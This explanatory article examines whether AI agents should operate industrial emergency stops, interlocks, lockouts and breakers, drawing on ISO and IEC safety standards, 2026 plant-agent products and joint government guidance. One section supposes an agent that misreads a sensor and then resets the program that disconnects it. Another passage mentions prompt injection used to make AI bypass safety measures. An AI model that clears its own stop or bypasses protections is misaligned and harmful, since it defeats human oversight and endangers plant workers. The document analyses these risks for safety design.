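# Should AI agents be permitted to operate emergency stops and safety interlocks?

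## What emergency stops, interlocks, lockouts and breakers do

Emergency stops, safety interlocks, lockouts and circuit breakers protect people in factories, process plants and power grids when ordinary controls fail or when someone has to reach into a machine. An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine with one movement. A safety interlock prevents a hazardous action unless certain conditions are met, such as a guard being closed. A lockout keeps equipment disconnected from its energy sources while people work on it, and a breaker opens an electrical circuit when a fault draws too much current. Most of this technology is old, and some of it works without a computer.

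Companies now sell AI agents for plant control rooms. An AI agent is software, built on a learned model, that chooses and carries out actions by itself, in this case through a plant's control system. People disagree about whether such agents should also be permitted to operate safety equipment. Some would keep AI out of safety decisions, some would allow it once it has passed the same kind of certification as other safety equipment, and others would let it stop equipment but leave restarting to people. Judging between these positions requires knowing what each safety device does and who or what triggers it.

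A mixer in a chemical plant can illustrate nearly everything that emergency stops, interlocks, lockouts and breakers do. A motor turns blades inside a closed steel vessel, where a liquid feed reacts with the contents and gives off gas. A hinged guard encloses the shaft between the motor and the vessel, and there is a red stop button on the frame. A sensor measures the pressure in the vessel and can trigger the feed valve to close. The motor gets its power through a breaker in the electrical room, next to a disconnect switch with a hole for a padlock.

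### The emergency stop

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. Its third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function intended to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machine or damage to work in progress. The function must "be initiated by a single human action". The standard covers all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

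The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it may not impair other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once engaged, it stays engaged until someone resets it, and until then no start command may have any effect on what it stopped. A person must reset it intentionally, on the device itself, and the reset must not start the machine.

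On the mixer, a worker who sees a sleeve catch in the shaft hits the button, which latches in and stops the motor. Start commands from the control room have no effect until somebody releases the button, and the blades then stay still until a separate start command arrives. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), specified that a reset only permits restarting and that a person could perform it only at the place where the stop began. For machines with a pull-wire instead of a button, it also required the instructions to tell users to inspect the machinery along the entire wire before resetting, to find out why someone had pulled it.

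The 2015 text also requires that a person be able to decide to press the button without thinking about what will follow. Designers choose beforehand how fast the machine slows and in what order its parts shut down. They also make sure that auxiliary equipment, such as brakes or magnetic chucks (which hold a workpiece in place), keeps running where losing it would create a new danger.

This design work includes choosing a stop category. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motor or mechanically disconnects the blades from it, with braking if necessary. Without a brake, the mixer's blades coast to a halt. A category 1 stop keeps the drive powered until the blades reach a controlled standstill, then cuts the power. The 2006 edition allows only these two categories for an emergency stop and leaves the choice to the machine's risk assessment. A category 2 stop brings the blades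 to a controlled standstill but leaves the power on. It is an ordinary control function, not an emergency stop, as the German sensor manufacturer Leuze explains in *E-Stop*.

Leuze also distinguishes "E-Stop", which safely stops a movement, from "E-Off", which safely cuts off the energy supply. Either can happen without the other. A drive can hold a machine still while voltage is still present, and a vertical axis without a brake can sink after the compressed air is cut off. If the mixer's head were held up by a pneumatic lift, cutting the air might bring it down on someone.

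The emergency stop button ranks low among protective measures. ISO classes it as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it in place of guards or other safety functions because, unlike a guard, it works only if someone notices the danger, is free to move and is close enough to reach it. Leuze cites a packaging-machine standard under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to reach a button, while a draft standard for long straight conveyors allows up to 20 metres. A shaft can pull in an arm well before anyone has walked 5 metres.

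Under this definition, software cannot "press" an emergency stop, because an emergency stop must begin with a human action. If a program halts the mixer, it has triggered an automatic safety stop, meaning a stop that a sensor or program starts with no human action. The motor may lose its power through the same contacts either way, but the obligations differ. ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop button to override everything else and stay latched. A program's stop command has those properties only if an engineer has built them in. Software also cannot release a mechanically latched button, so on a machine that follows ISO 13850, an AI agent cannot clear a stop that a worker made by hand. The open questions are whether an agent may start automatic stops, and whether it may clear or disable the protective functions that respond to software.

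### Interlocks, trips and breakers

The mixer's guard has an interlock. A switch cuts power to the motor when the guard is opened, and the motor cannot start while the guard stays open. Closing the guard should allow the motor to be started but not start it. Where blades or shafts take time to coast to a stop, designers often add a bolt that holds the guard shut until they do. Process plants and power stations also use interlocks, commonly called "permissives", to enforce the order of a start-up. For example, a turbine's start sequence will not move to the next step until the lubricating oil has reached the required pressure.

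The pressure trip is a type of safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), governs these systems in the process industries. India adopted the 2003 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), and the IEC has since revised the original. In a safety instrumented system, sensors measure the process, a logic solver compares the measurements with set limits, and final elements, usually valves or contactors, act on the result. On the mixer, the pressure transmitter sends its reading to the logic solver, which shuts the feed valve once the pressure crosses the trip point. The plant keeps the safety system separate from the ordinary control system so that one failure does not disable both.

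IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify what such a system must do before anyone builds it. For each function, they must specify the trip point, the response time, how the system resets after a shutdown, the conditions for any bypass and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, which are trips when no hazard was present. They must also define the safe state, the condition in which the hazard is under control. The safe state for the guard interlock is standstill, but the pressure hazard may need a different one. If the reaction needs stirring to stay even, the safe state could be a shut feed valve with the blades still turning. The standard notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process, and that two conditions, each safe alone, can create a hazard together, for instance when several vessels vent into the same flare at once.

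Once the system has brought the process to its safe state, it must keep the process there until a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. The standard also normally requires a manual shutdown, such as a push button, that acts on the valves without going through the logic solver, so a person can still shut off the feed if the program has failed.

Electrical protection follows the same pattern of sensor, logic and final element. A protective relay measures current or voltage and compares it with its settings. If it detects a fault, it signals a breaker to separate its contacts and interrupt the current. Small breakers, like the one that feeds the mixer, have the sensing built in. In a substation the relay and the breaker are separate devices, and operators can usually open and close the breaker from a distant control room, so software could operate it too. A breaker's automatic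 trip protects cables and equipment from excess current, and people from some of the consequences, such as fire. It does not protect someone caught in the mixer's shaft, because a motor can injure a person while drawing a normal current.

### Why switching off is not locking out

Suppose a fitter has to climb into the vessel to replace a blade. The mixer is off, the guard is open and someone has pressed the emergency stop. The fitter is still not safe. A stop button, an interlock and a control-room command all act on the controls without isolating the machine from its energy supply, so power still reaches the starter. A colleague may release the button without knowing that anyone is inside, or a fault in the control circuit might energise the motor. ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

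A lockout keeps a machine disconnected from its energy sources while people work on it. To lock out the mixer, the fitter opens the disconnect switch, which physically breaks the electrical supply, and locks it open with a personal padlock. The fitter also closes the feed line's valve and locks it shut. These switches and valves are called energy-isolating devices, a category that excludes push buttons. The fitter then releases any stored energy, such as that in a pressurized vessel or a raised load, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it will not run. If several people are working on the mixer, each adds a lock, and the power stays off until every lock is removed. Some sites use tags, which warn people not to restore the power but do not physically prevent it. In the United States, Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules govern these practices.

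The padlock is the only thing on the mixer that shows a particular fitter may be inside. Pressure and motor current readings don't contain that information, and a plant whose instruments show it as idle may be idle because somebody is in the vessel.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

Any of these devices can fail in two ways. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes safe failures, which can cause spurious trips, from dangerous failures, which may prevent the system from working when it is needed. If the mixer's pressure sensor reads too high, the feed valve closes unnecessarily and the plant loses a batch. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, nobody notices the fault until the pressure rises and the valve stays open.

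The safety integrity level (SIL) is a four-level scale for dangerous failures. It comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, whose second edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). IEC 61511 adapts the scheme for process plants. The unit of measurement depends on how often the safety function has to act. According to HSE's *Control systems*, a function that has to act no more than once a year works in low demand mode and is measured by the probability that it fails when needed. A function that acts more often, or all the time, is measured by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

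| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate as an average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

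The per-demand figures come from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. The hourly figures for the first three levels come from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related machinery standard, and the figure for the fourth comes from IEC 61511. SIL 4 hardly matters in practice, since IEC 61511 directs process plants to avoid it where they reasonably can because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain.

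To illustrate the bands, suppose the pressure in the mixer reaches the trip point once every two years, and the trip is a SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand. The expected rate of unprotected pressure rises is then 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years. The 0.005 is an average over time. HSE explains that the chance of a hidden dangerous fault grows until someone finds and repairs it, so the figure holds only if technicians test the trip at least as often as was assumed in calculating it.

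Two further rules in the Bureau of Indian Standards text bear on AI, although neither mentions it. Under the first, a plant that counts its ordinary control system as a layer of protection may claim only a risk reduction of less than 10, which is short of SIL 1, unless that system itself meets the safety standard. The same limit would apply to an AI agent acting through the ordinary control system, however capable the agent was. Under the second, when a human action forms part of a safety instrumented system, the calculation must include the availability and reliability of that action. The framework can therefore accommodate a fallible decision-maker, provided that somebody can defensibly estimate how often it fails.

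The SIL does not limit spurious trips, so the specification must set a separate limit. A function that needlessly tripped the mixer every day could still qualify for SIL 3.

### The operations a permission could cover

"Operating" a safety device covers several acts, and a plant can grant or withhold permission for each of them separately.

| Operation | On the mixer | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
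| Trip | Stop the motor, shut the feed valve or open the breaker | Lose a batch, or cause harm where the process has to keep running |
| Reset | Clear the pressure trip so that the feed valve may open again | Remove the barrier while its cause persists |
| Restart | Set the blades turning | Injure someone at the shaft or in the vessel |
| Bypass | Disable the pressure trip while a technician tests the sensor | Leave the hazard without protection |
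| Change a trip limit | Raise the pressure at which the feed valve shuts | Make the trip act too late |
| Apply or remove a lock | Padlock the disconnect switch, or take the padlock off | Isolate the wrong machine, or restore power to one with a person inside |

The standards treat reset and restart as separate actions, although the two look alike from a control room and some installations combine them in a single command. After a reset, equipment can move again but doesn't until it is restarted. Anyone who resets equipment after a trip has in effect judged that the cause of the trip is gone.

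Bypasses and changed limits are harder to notice than a trip, which stops the machine. A mixer with a disabled pressure trip runs as before, and the missing protection shows only when the pressure climbs. IEC 61511 therefore restricts such changes. Bypass switches need a key lock or a password, an alarm or a procedure has to alert the operator to any bypass, and the bypass should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. The operator's screen must not allow changes to the safety program. Smart sensors need protection against inadvertent remote changes, unless a safety review has approved remote writing. "Forcing" an input, which means overwriting a real measurement with a chosen value, must not be part of operating procedures, and maintenance staff may do it on a system in service only under special procedures and access controls.

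A control-room operator who is allowed to trip the mixer therefore cannot necessarily bypass its trip. Plants already use keys, passwords and separate engineering terminals to divide these powers among people, and they could apply the same divisions to an AI agent.

### Learned components, AI agents and what was on sale in 2026

In this field, "AI" can mean either a learned component or an agent. A learned component is a model trained on data to do one fixed job, such as a camera system that detects whether a person is near the mixer and outputs "person" or "no person". It can be wrong, but engineers can list its outputs in advance, connect each to a fixed response and count its errors on test images. An AI agent receives a goal and a set of tools and works out what to do. Given access to the mixer's controls, it might lower the feed rate, switch to another sensor, stop the motor or message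 the shift supervisor, possibly in an order nobody foresaw. Because an agent also chooses the action, evidence that a camera detects people reliably is of little use in judging whether an agent would choose well among resets, restarts and bypasses.

Most of the plant agents that vendors announced in 2026 detect, diagnose and advise. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, presented five agents for power and water plants in July and planned to launch them in the fall. They rank alarms when hundreds arrive at once, look for the causes of trips, watch for wear in equipment, find badly tuned control loops and explain why a start-up sequence has stalled. In one early deployment, an agent found in seconds which permissive had failed, which would previously have taken hours of reading logic diagrams. The agent diagnosed the interlock but did not override it, and Emerson's agents act only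 with human approval. The four agents that ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched in September detect anomalies, suggest remedies, record operators' observations and draft handover summaries for the next shift. The company lists no function that writes to the controls.

At least one product on offer in 2026 does write to controls. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions", and planned to sell it from the third quarter of the year. It demonstrated the system in a live proof of concept at a Borouge petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, which Russ Ford wrote for Honeywell in August, reports that an agent there identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself, with minimal oversight from operators (Ford, 2026). Ford calls this a closed-loop operation, which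 means that the agent's output reached the process without waiting for a person.

*Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), in the trade magazine Control Global, gives replacing a drifted sensor's reading with a calculated value as its example of autonomous action. Honeywell runs the AI apart from the core control layer and has the plant's own experts verify every situation and its response before operators can use it. A company manager said the system does not generate responses in real time, because AI can hallucinate problems. The product is therefore more constrained than the word "agent" suggests, since its actions are largely chosen at the engineering stage. Other functions involve a person at run time. *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder*, also in Control Global, reports that a user can tell the platform's assistant to cut a feed rate if a certain temperature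 is reached, and the assistant asks for confirmation.

Whether an agent's replacement of a sensor value counts as routine control or as tampering with protection depends on where the value goes. In ordinary control, the replacement is often harmless. If the value is an input to the mixer's pressure trip, however, replacing it would be forcing, in the sense of IEC 61511, and a wrong calculated value could keep the feed valve open while the pressure rose.

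None of these vendors advertises an agent that trips, resets or bypasses a safety function, or that has any part in a lockout. Ford wants each organisation to write down which actions an AI may only suggest, which it may carry out, and when a person or the older automation overrules it. Such announcements show what companies offer, but are poor evidence of how the products perform or what plants have allowed them to do. They do show that AI has begun to move from advising to acting in ordinary process control, which a barrier separates from the safety systems.

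## The case for keeping AI out of safety decisions

Opponents of letting AI operate safety systems can cite joint guidance that nine government agencies from seven countries, including the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published in December 2025. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers and networks that control physical equipment. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and concludes that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Many AI agents run on LLMs, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

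The agencies do not distinguish tripping a safety device from resetting or bypassing it. Leaving the mixer running is as much a safety decision as stopping it, so a plain reading of their sentence covers every operation on the mixer's safety equipment.

### Why the agencies distrust AI with safety

The agencies' advice focuses on models that learn their behaviour from data, including LLMs and the agents that use them. The agencies do not object to automation in itself, though they define AI broadly enough to include conventional control programs and some safety instrumented systems. The mixer's pressure trip would probably count.

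One argument for keeping LLMs out of safety decisions is that they can hallucinate, giving a plausible but false answer that an operator may act on. LLM developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same readings can produce different responses. When a technician applies a test pressure to a mixer's pressure trip and the feed valve closes, that is good evidence of what the trip will do next time. The same test on an LLM would be much weaker evidence of what it will do next time.

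Learned models also drift, losing accuracy as the process moves away from the data they were trained on. If the plant switches to a thicker recipe, the mixer's normal motor current rises, and a model trained on the old recipe may report an overload that isn't there. Engineers may struggle to find out why a model made a mistake, which makes the error hard to correct and the system hard to audit. Researchers are working on tools that explain a model's decisions, but the agencies say it is unclear whether those tools would be adequate for industrial equipment.

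The agencies also say that an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements, and that running it in the cloud can add delay. They add that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make errors, and that AI can link actions more tightly, so that one failure spreads. For example, if a single agent controlled the mixer's feed, its cooling and the vent to the flare, one wrong estimate of the reaction rate would disturb all three. Finally, the agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI into bypassing safety measures, for example by hiding instructions in the material a model reads (prompt injection).

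These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of AI than to others. A plant can reduce delay by running a small model next to the machine, and limit drift by freezing the model and retesting it after each process change. Hallucination is mainly a problem with models that generate text. Opacity is harder to avoid because it affects simple learned components as well as agents. The agencies give no failure rates for these problems, so their conclusion rests on expert judgement.

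### What the guidance recommends and what it allows

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person takes part in the decision. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI system changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and defined points in the process at which a person has to step in. In a statement released the same day, NSA (2025) gave the general advice that plants should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

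Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want operators to decide in advance how poor an AI system's outputs must become before the plant switches back. They also want emergency procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system and the system has no standing access to the plant. Their example is a maintenance model that reads data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. An agent connected this way could warn that the mixer's pressure was climbing, but it could not trip the motor, reset the valve or bypass anything, whatever output it produced, because it would have no connection to the controls.

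The agencies say that following the guidance is voluntary and that it does not override existing legal duties. A plant that gave an LLM control of its safety trips would be going against the advice of nine agencies, but the guidance itself would not make this illegal.

The guidance also leaves more room for AI than its best-known sentence suggests. In a table of established and potential uses, the agencies report that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained predictive classification models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and "maintaining a known safe state". Maintaining a safe state can be a safety task, as when the mixer's blades have to keep turning after the feed valve shuts. The agencies describe these uses without endorsing them, but they evidently distinguish a small model with one fixed job from an LLM that decides what to do.

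### How IEC 61508-3 rates AI techniques

Engineers who design safety systems have had a warning about AI since at least 2010. That year's edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind the safety integrity level (SIL) scale, grades software techniques for each SIL in its third part. The table on software architecture includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *AI at work* (2021), the technique is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. From SIL 2 to SIL 4 it is "not recommended", though a developer may still use it after justifying the choice to the safety assessor.

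*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the properties that AI may compromise under the standard: correctness against the safety requirements, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives complexity as a main objection. It cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's observation that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. A pressure trip with one limit is simple in this sense, while a neural network is complicated, however well it performs.

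Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the row concerns AI that corrects faults in the control system. This is narrower than people who cite the row against all AI tend to assume. The next row gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Either technique would make the control system unpredictable. Braband and Schäbe consider a learned component that performs the safety function itself, such as a camera that detects people, to be a different case. Another part of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient support for predicting faults, correcting them and supervising equipment.

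On this reading, the standard's row on fault correction applies more closely to some AI agents than to cameras. When Honeywell's system replaces drifted sensor readings, for example, it is correcting faults in the ordinary sense. Doing this inside a SIL 2 pressure trip would be close to what the standard advises against.

According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the nuclear software standard IEC 60880 and the avionics standard DO-178C also exclude AI at high integrity levels, while the automotive standard ISO 26262 does not mention it. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* records that a working group preparing an amendment to the railway software standard plans to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

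The third edition of IEC 61508 was nearly finished in early December 2026 but had not yet replaced the 2010 ratings. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts an ISO and IEC technical report, describes the AI rating as under review. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3* shows that voting on the new software part closed on 13 November 2026. It lists ten technical changes, none of which mentions the AI rating. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

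The new edition does change how the standard treats AI in general, by sorting software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I software under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. The 2025 draft of IEC's first part applies to class I and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification, to class II. It offers no route for class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL. IEC's draft software part mentions class III beside class II, but the wording leaves its status unclear. The supporting specification is also recent. The comment period on its volume of examples closed only in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a record kept by Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

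An agent that works out its own sequence of actions would be hard to place in class I. The new edition therefore provides a way to use some learned components, but it is little help to anyone who wants to put an LLM-based agent inside a safety function.

### Why plants separate control from protection

The objections about hallucination, drift and opacity concern the quality of today's AI, and better models could resolve them. The argument from independence would still apply even if models improved greatly, because it is about how the plant is arranged.

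Safety standards separate protection from control, as with the mixer's pressure trip, so that one fault cannot defeat both. For industrial furnaces, a requirement reproduced by Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, a Czech database of product rules, extends this separation to the protective system's sensors, which "shall be independent from the process control system". The two systems may exchange operating information only if doing so cannot compromise safety. If the mixer's ordinary controller overfeeds the vessel because its pressure sensor has stuck, a trip with its own transmitter still receives the true pressure.

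Keeping the interlock separate from the control system can make accidents much rarer. Suppose the mixer's control system lets the pressure run away once in 10 years, and the interlock fails to shut the feed valve 1 time in 100 when it is needed. If the two fail independently, the expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one AI agent does both jobs, and that any error that makes it lose control of the pressure also stops it from shutting the valve. The interlock then prevents none of these accidents, and the plant should expect one every 10 years.

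An agent could wrongly classify a correct pressure reading as sensor drift and replace it with a lower calculated value. Because the calculated pressure looks normal, the agent would keep feeding the vessel and would not trip the interlock. The same wrong inference would create the hazard and disable the response to it.

Most real arrangements would fall between full independence and complete overlap. The table uses the same assumptions and varies only the share of control failures that also defeat the interlock.

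| Share of control failures that defeat the interlock too | Expected accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00199 | about 500 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0109 | about 92 years |
| All | 0.1 | 10 years |

Even a small overlap between control failures and interlock failures raises the accident rate sharply. If 1 control failure in 100 also defeats the interlock, the rate roughly doubles, and at 1 in 10 it rises about elevenfold. To be as safe as two separate systems, a single agent doing both jobs could lose control of the pressure only once in 1,000 years, a hundred times less often than the control system in the example. Testing an agent for long enough to show that would be very difficult.

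The draft of IEC 61508-1 also cautions against relying on one system, noting that safety in most situations depends on several systems using different technologies. It does not let a plant claim that any single electronic safety system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 demands. This limit would still apply to a better AI agent, because the agent would be a single system.

A fatal road accident shows how people can merge the layers in practice. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts how an experimental automated Uber car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the five seconds before the collision. Volvo had built automatic braking into the car, but it was disabled in favour of Uber's system,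 which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. Ladkin does not claim that Volvo's brakes would have saved her, but disabling them left Uber's system as the only automatic protection against its own misjudgement.

### An agent's authority over its own stop

The independence argument is especially strong for the control that switches the agent off. The red button on the mixer's frame stops the blades but may not disconnect the agent, which could go on adjusting the feed. A plant that lets an agent operate equipment therefore needs a second stop that disconnects the agent and hands control to conventional automation or a person.

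People need a stop that halts an AI agent only when the agent is wrong, so it matters how often the agent would leave the stop alone at those moments. Its average behaviour is a poor guide to this. An agent might respect the stop on 999 ordinary occasions out of 1,000 and still override it nearly every time it mattered, if the error that made the stop necessary also made the stop look like a mistake to the agent.

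The agent that has misclassified the mixer's pressure reading might push the feed rate past a fixed limit, causing a simple program to disconnect the agent. If the agent can reset that program, it may classify the disconnection as another false alarm and clear it. This could happen even if the agent has no wish to survive. Experimenters have tested whether agents interfere with controls of this kind, but the argument requires only that the same wrong inference can affect both how the agent runs the equipment and how it responds to the stop.

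Several recommendations in the joint guidance depend on keeping AI out of safety decisions, though the guidance does not make that argument itself. CISA and its partners want vendor contracts to give the operator control over when AI features can be disabled. They also want plants to set thresholds for reverting to conventional automation. These thresholds and the fallback would not protect anyone from an agent that could edit or cancel them.

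The argument is compatible with letting an agent trigger its own stop. An agent that can disconnect itself when its inputs no longer make sense adds a way to stop the plant without removing any others. The danger is in letting the agent delay, reset or bypass the stop, or change the limit that triggers it.

### A separate AI, and hazards that fixed logic misses

The independence argument rules out sharing one system between control and protection, whether or not that system is an AI. As supporters of AI can point out, it does not rule out a separate AI used only for protection. A plant could give a protective model its own sensors and computer, and connect it so that the agent running the mixer could not alter its output. The ISO and IEC technical report, in the version from the Bureau of Indian Standards, allows for something like this. The monitor that checks an AI component can be a conventionally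 developed mechanism or another AI, such as one with different training or a different type of algorithm. The report also advises developers to consider diversity in the training data and the hardware.

The reply is partly right, but agents on separate hardware can still make the same error. Two agents running on the same LLM, or two models trained on the same plant's records, might misread an unusual reaction in the same way. The plant would then be somewhere in the middle of the table above, and its operators would not know which row applied. A mechanical pressure switch can fail too, but it is unlikely to fail because of anything that misled a language model. The case for using a pressure switch remains strong for any hazard it can detect.

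But many hazards have no such switch. Neither the mixer's pressure trip nor its guard interlock can detect a worker with a loose sleeve reaching past a damaged guard, though a camera with a learned model might. The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text says that developers often use AI where the physics is too complex for a scientific model. Those are also the cases where an engineer would find it hardest to write a fixed trip. Ladkin accepts that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with learned "black box" software, but notes that road vehicles use automated vision anyway because of what it can do. Ladkin also describes NASA flights in which a neural network helped pilots fly an F-15 normally with some control surfaces out of action. Those flights had human pilots aboard and took place over thinly populated desert, so they show that the capability exists but not that it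 is safe in general use. Analog Devices suggests that the benefits of AI may become so great that the guidance in IEC 61508 will have to change.

Under the joint guidance, the AI raises an alarm and a person decides what to do, which works for slow hazards. If the mixer's bearings are wearing out over several weeks, a ban on AI safety decisions does almost no harm. It does more harm when a shaft catches a sleeve, because the injury may be over before anyone in the control room has read the alarm.

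A ban's effect on safety therefore depends on which accidents a plant has. Suppose the mixer's separate pressure trip limits that hazard to one accident in 1,000 years, while hazards that no fixed device can detect cause one accident in 50 years. The total is 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021 a year, or one accident in about 48 years. Suppose the plant then adds a separate camera system that can only stop the mixer, and it catches half of the events that the fixed devices miss. A device that fails half the time is far too unreliable for SIL 1, but it would cut the total to 0.011 a year, or one accident in about 91 years. The plant would lose that gain if it removed a guard because the camera was there, or if false stops annoyed the operators so much that they switched the camera off.

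## The case for certified AI inside safety functions

Supporters of certification think AI may perform a safety function once it has passed an assessment, which is also what plants expect of relays, valves and conventional software. For example, an AI camera that stops a mixer when a worker gets too close to the shaft is worth having only if it works about as well as its designers think it does, so supporters want an assessor to check this before the camera goes into service.

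The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, some equipment makers and the European Union (EU) all work on this assumption. EU legislators chose to regulate learned safety components rather than ban them. The subcommittee's main text so far, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is meant to help developers use AI appropriately in safety functions.

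TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, also describes a precedent. Safety engineers once dealt mainly with random hardware failures, but when software began to perform safety functions, they developed methods for avoiding design mistakes. Supporters of certified AI expect engineers to do the same for learned models. The comparison is imperfect, because an assessor can check conventional software against the specification it was written from. A learned model gets its behaviour mainly from data, so it may contain no line of code that corresponds to "stop if a person is within two metres".

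### What a learned detector adds

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something breaks a beam. It works well at a fixed boundary that only people cross. But if driverless trucks bring drums to the mixer through an open bay, a curtain across the bay would stop the blades at every delivery. Engineers can suspend the curtain while a truck passes, but it may then miss a person who walks in beside the truck. A camera with a learned detector could ignore the truck and react to the person.

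*PROTECT*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a prototype of this kind for people working alongside robots. The institute is developing it with a sister institute and wants it to outperform light barriers by distinguishing people from other things in view. A more cautious white paper from Fraunhofer IKS says AI person detection must meet the same safety standards as other software, and reports that technical and legal obstacles prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

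Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a camera sensor certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and called it the first of its kind in the world. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine within milliseconds or prevents it from starting. The certificate is evidence that an assessor accepted the design for a modest level of risk reduction, but it is weaker evidence of how often the sensor would miss someone crouching behind a drum in a dusty hall.

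### How TR 5469 sorts the uses of AI

TR 5469 covers three ways of using AI. In the first, AI performs the safety function, as when the camera stops the mixer. In the second, AI runs equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, as when an agent sets the feed rate while the ordinary pressure trip stays in place. In the third, engineers use AI to design a safety function, for example to help write the trip's program.

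These uses carry different risks, so TR 5469 offers a finer scale of usage levels, though only as an example. The mixer cases in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the mixer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A camera that stops the blades when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that looks for faults in the trip's pressure transmitter |
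| B1 | A development tool for a function that decides automatically | A tool that helps write the program of the pressure trip |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that does not decide automatically | A tool that helps write the trip's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent that sets the feed rate, and so affects how often the pressure reaches the trip point |
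| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that predicts batch quality from a copy of the plant's data |

The second scale has three technology classes, which the new edition of IEC 61508 also uses. A simple formula that estimates pressure from temperature, with coefficients that an engineer chose or checked, is class I. A neural network that detects people could be class II if its developers can identify sufficient extra tests, and is otherwise class III. One product can contain parts from several classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

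Together, the two scales determine what a developer can do. Class I technology can be used at any level under existing standards, and class II technology can be used at any level if it meets additional requirements. For class III, TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. The class is irrelevant only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

Level D is also the only level at which a model may continue learning in service. At all other levels it may learn only during development, because a model that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

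Level C is useful because it includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A camera too unreliable for SIL 1 could fit there, as an addition to the guard and interlock. Supporters of certification can therefore accept quite unreliable AI, provided the risk stays acceptable without it.

### What an assessor would examine

For class II technology, TR 5469 suggests examining the AI in three stages: how developers acquire the data, how the model learns from them, and how it turns new inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter, find methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the result. These criteria support an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

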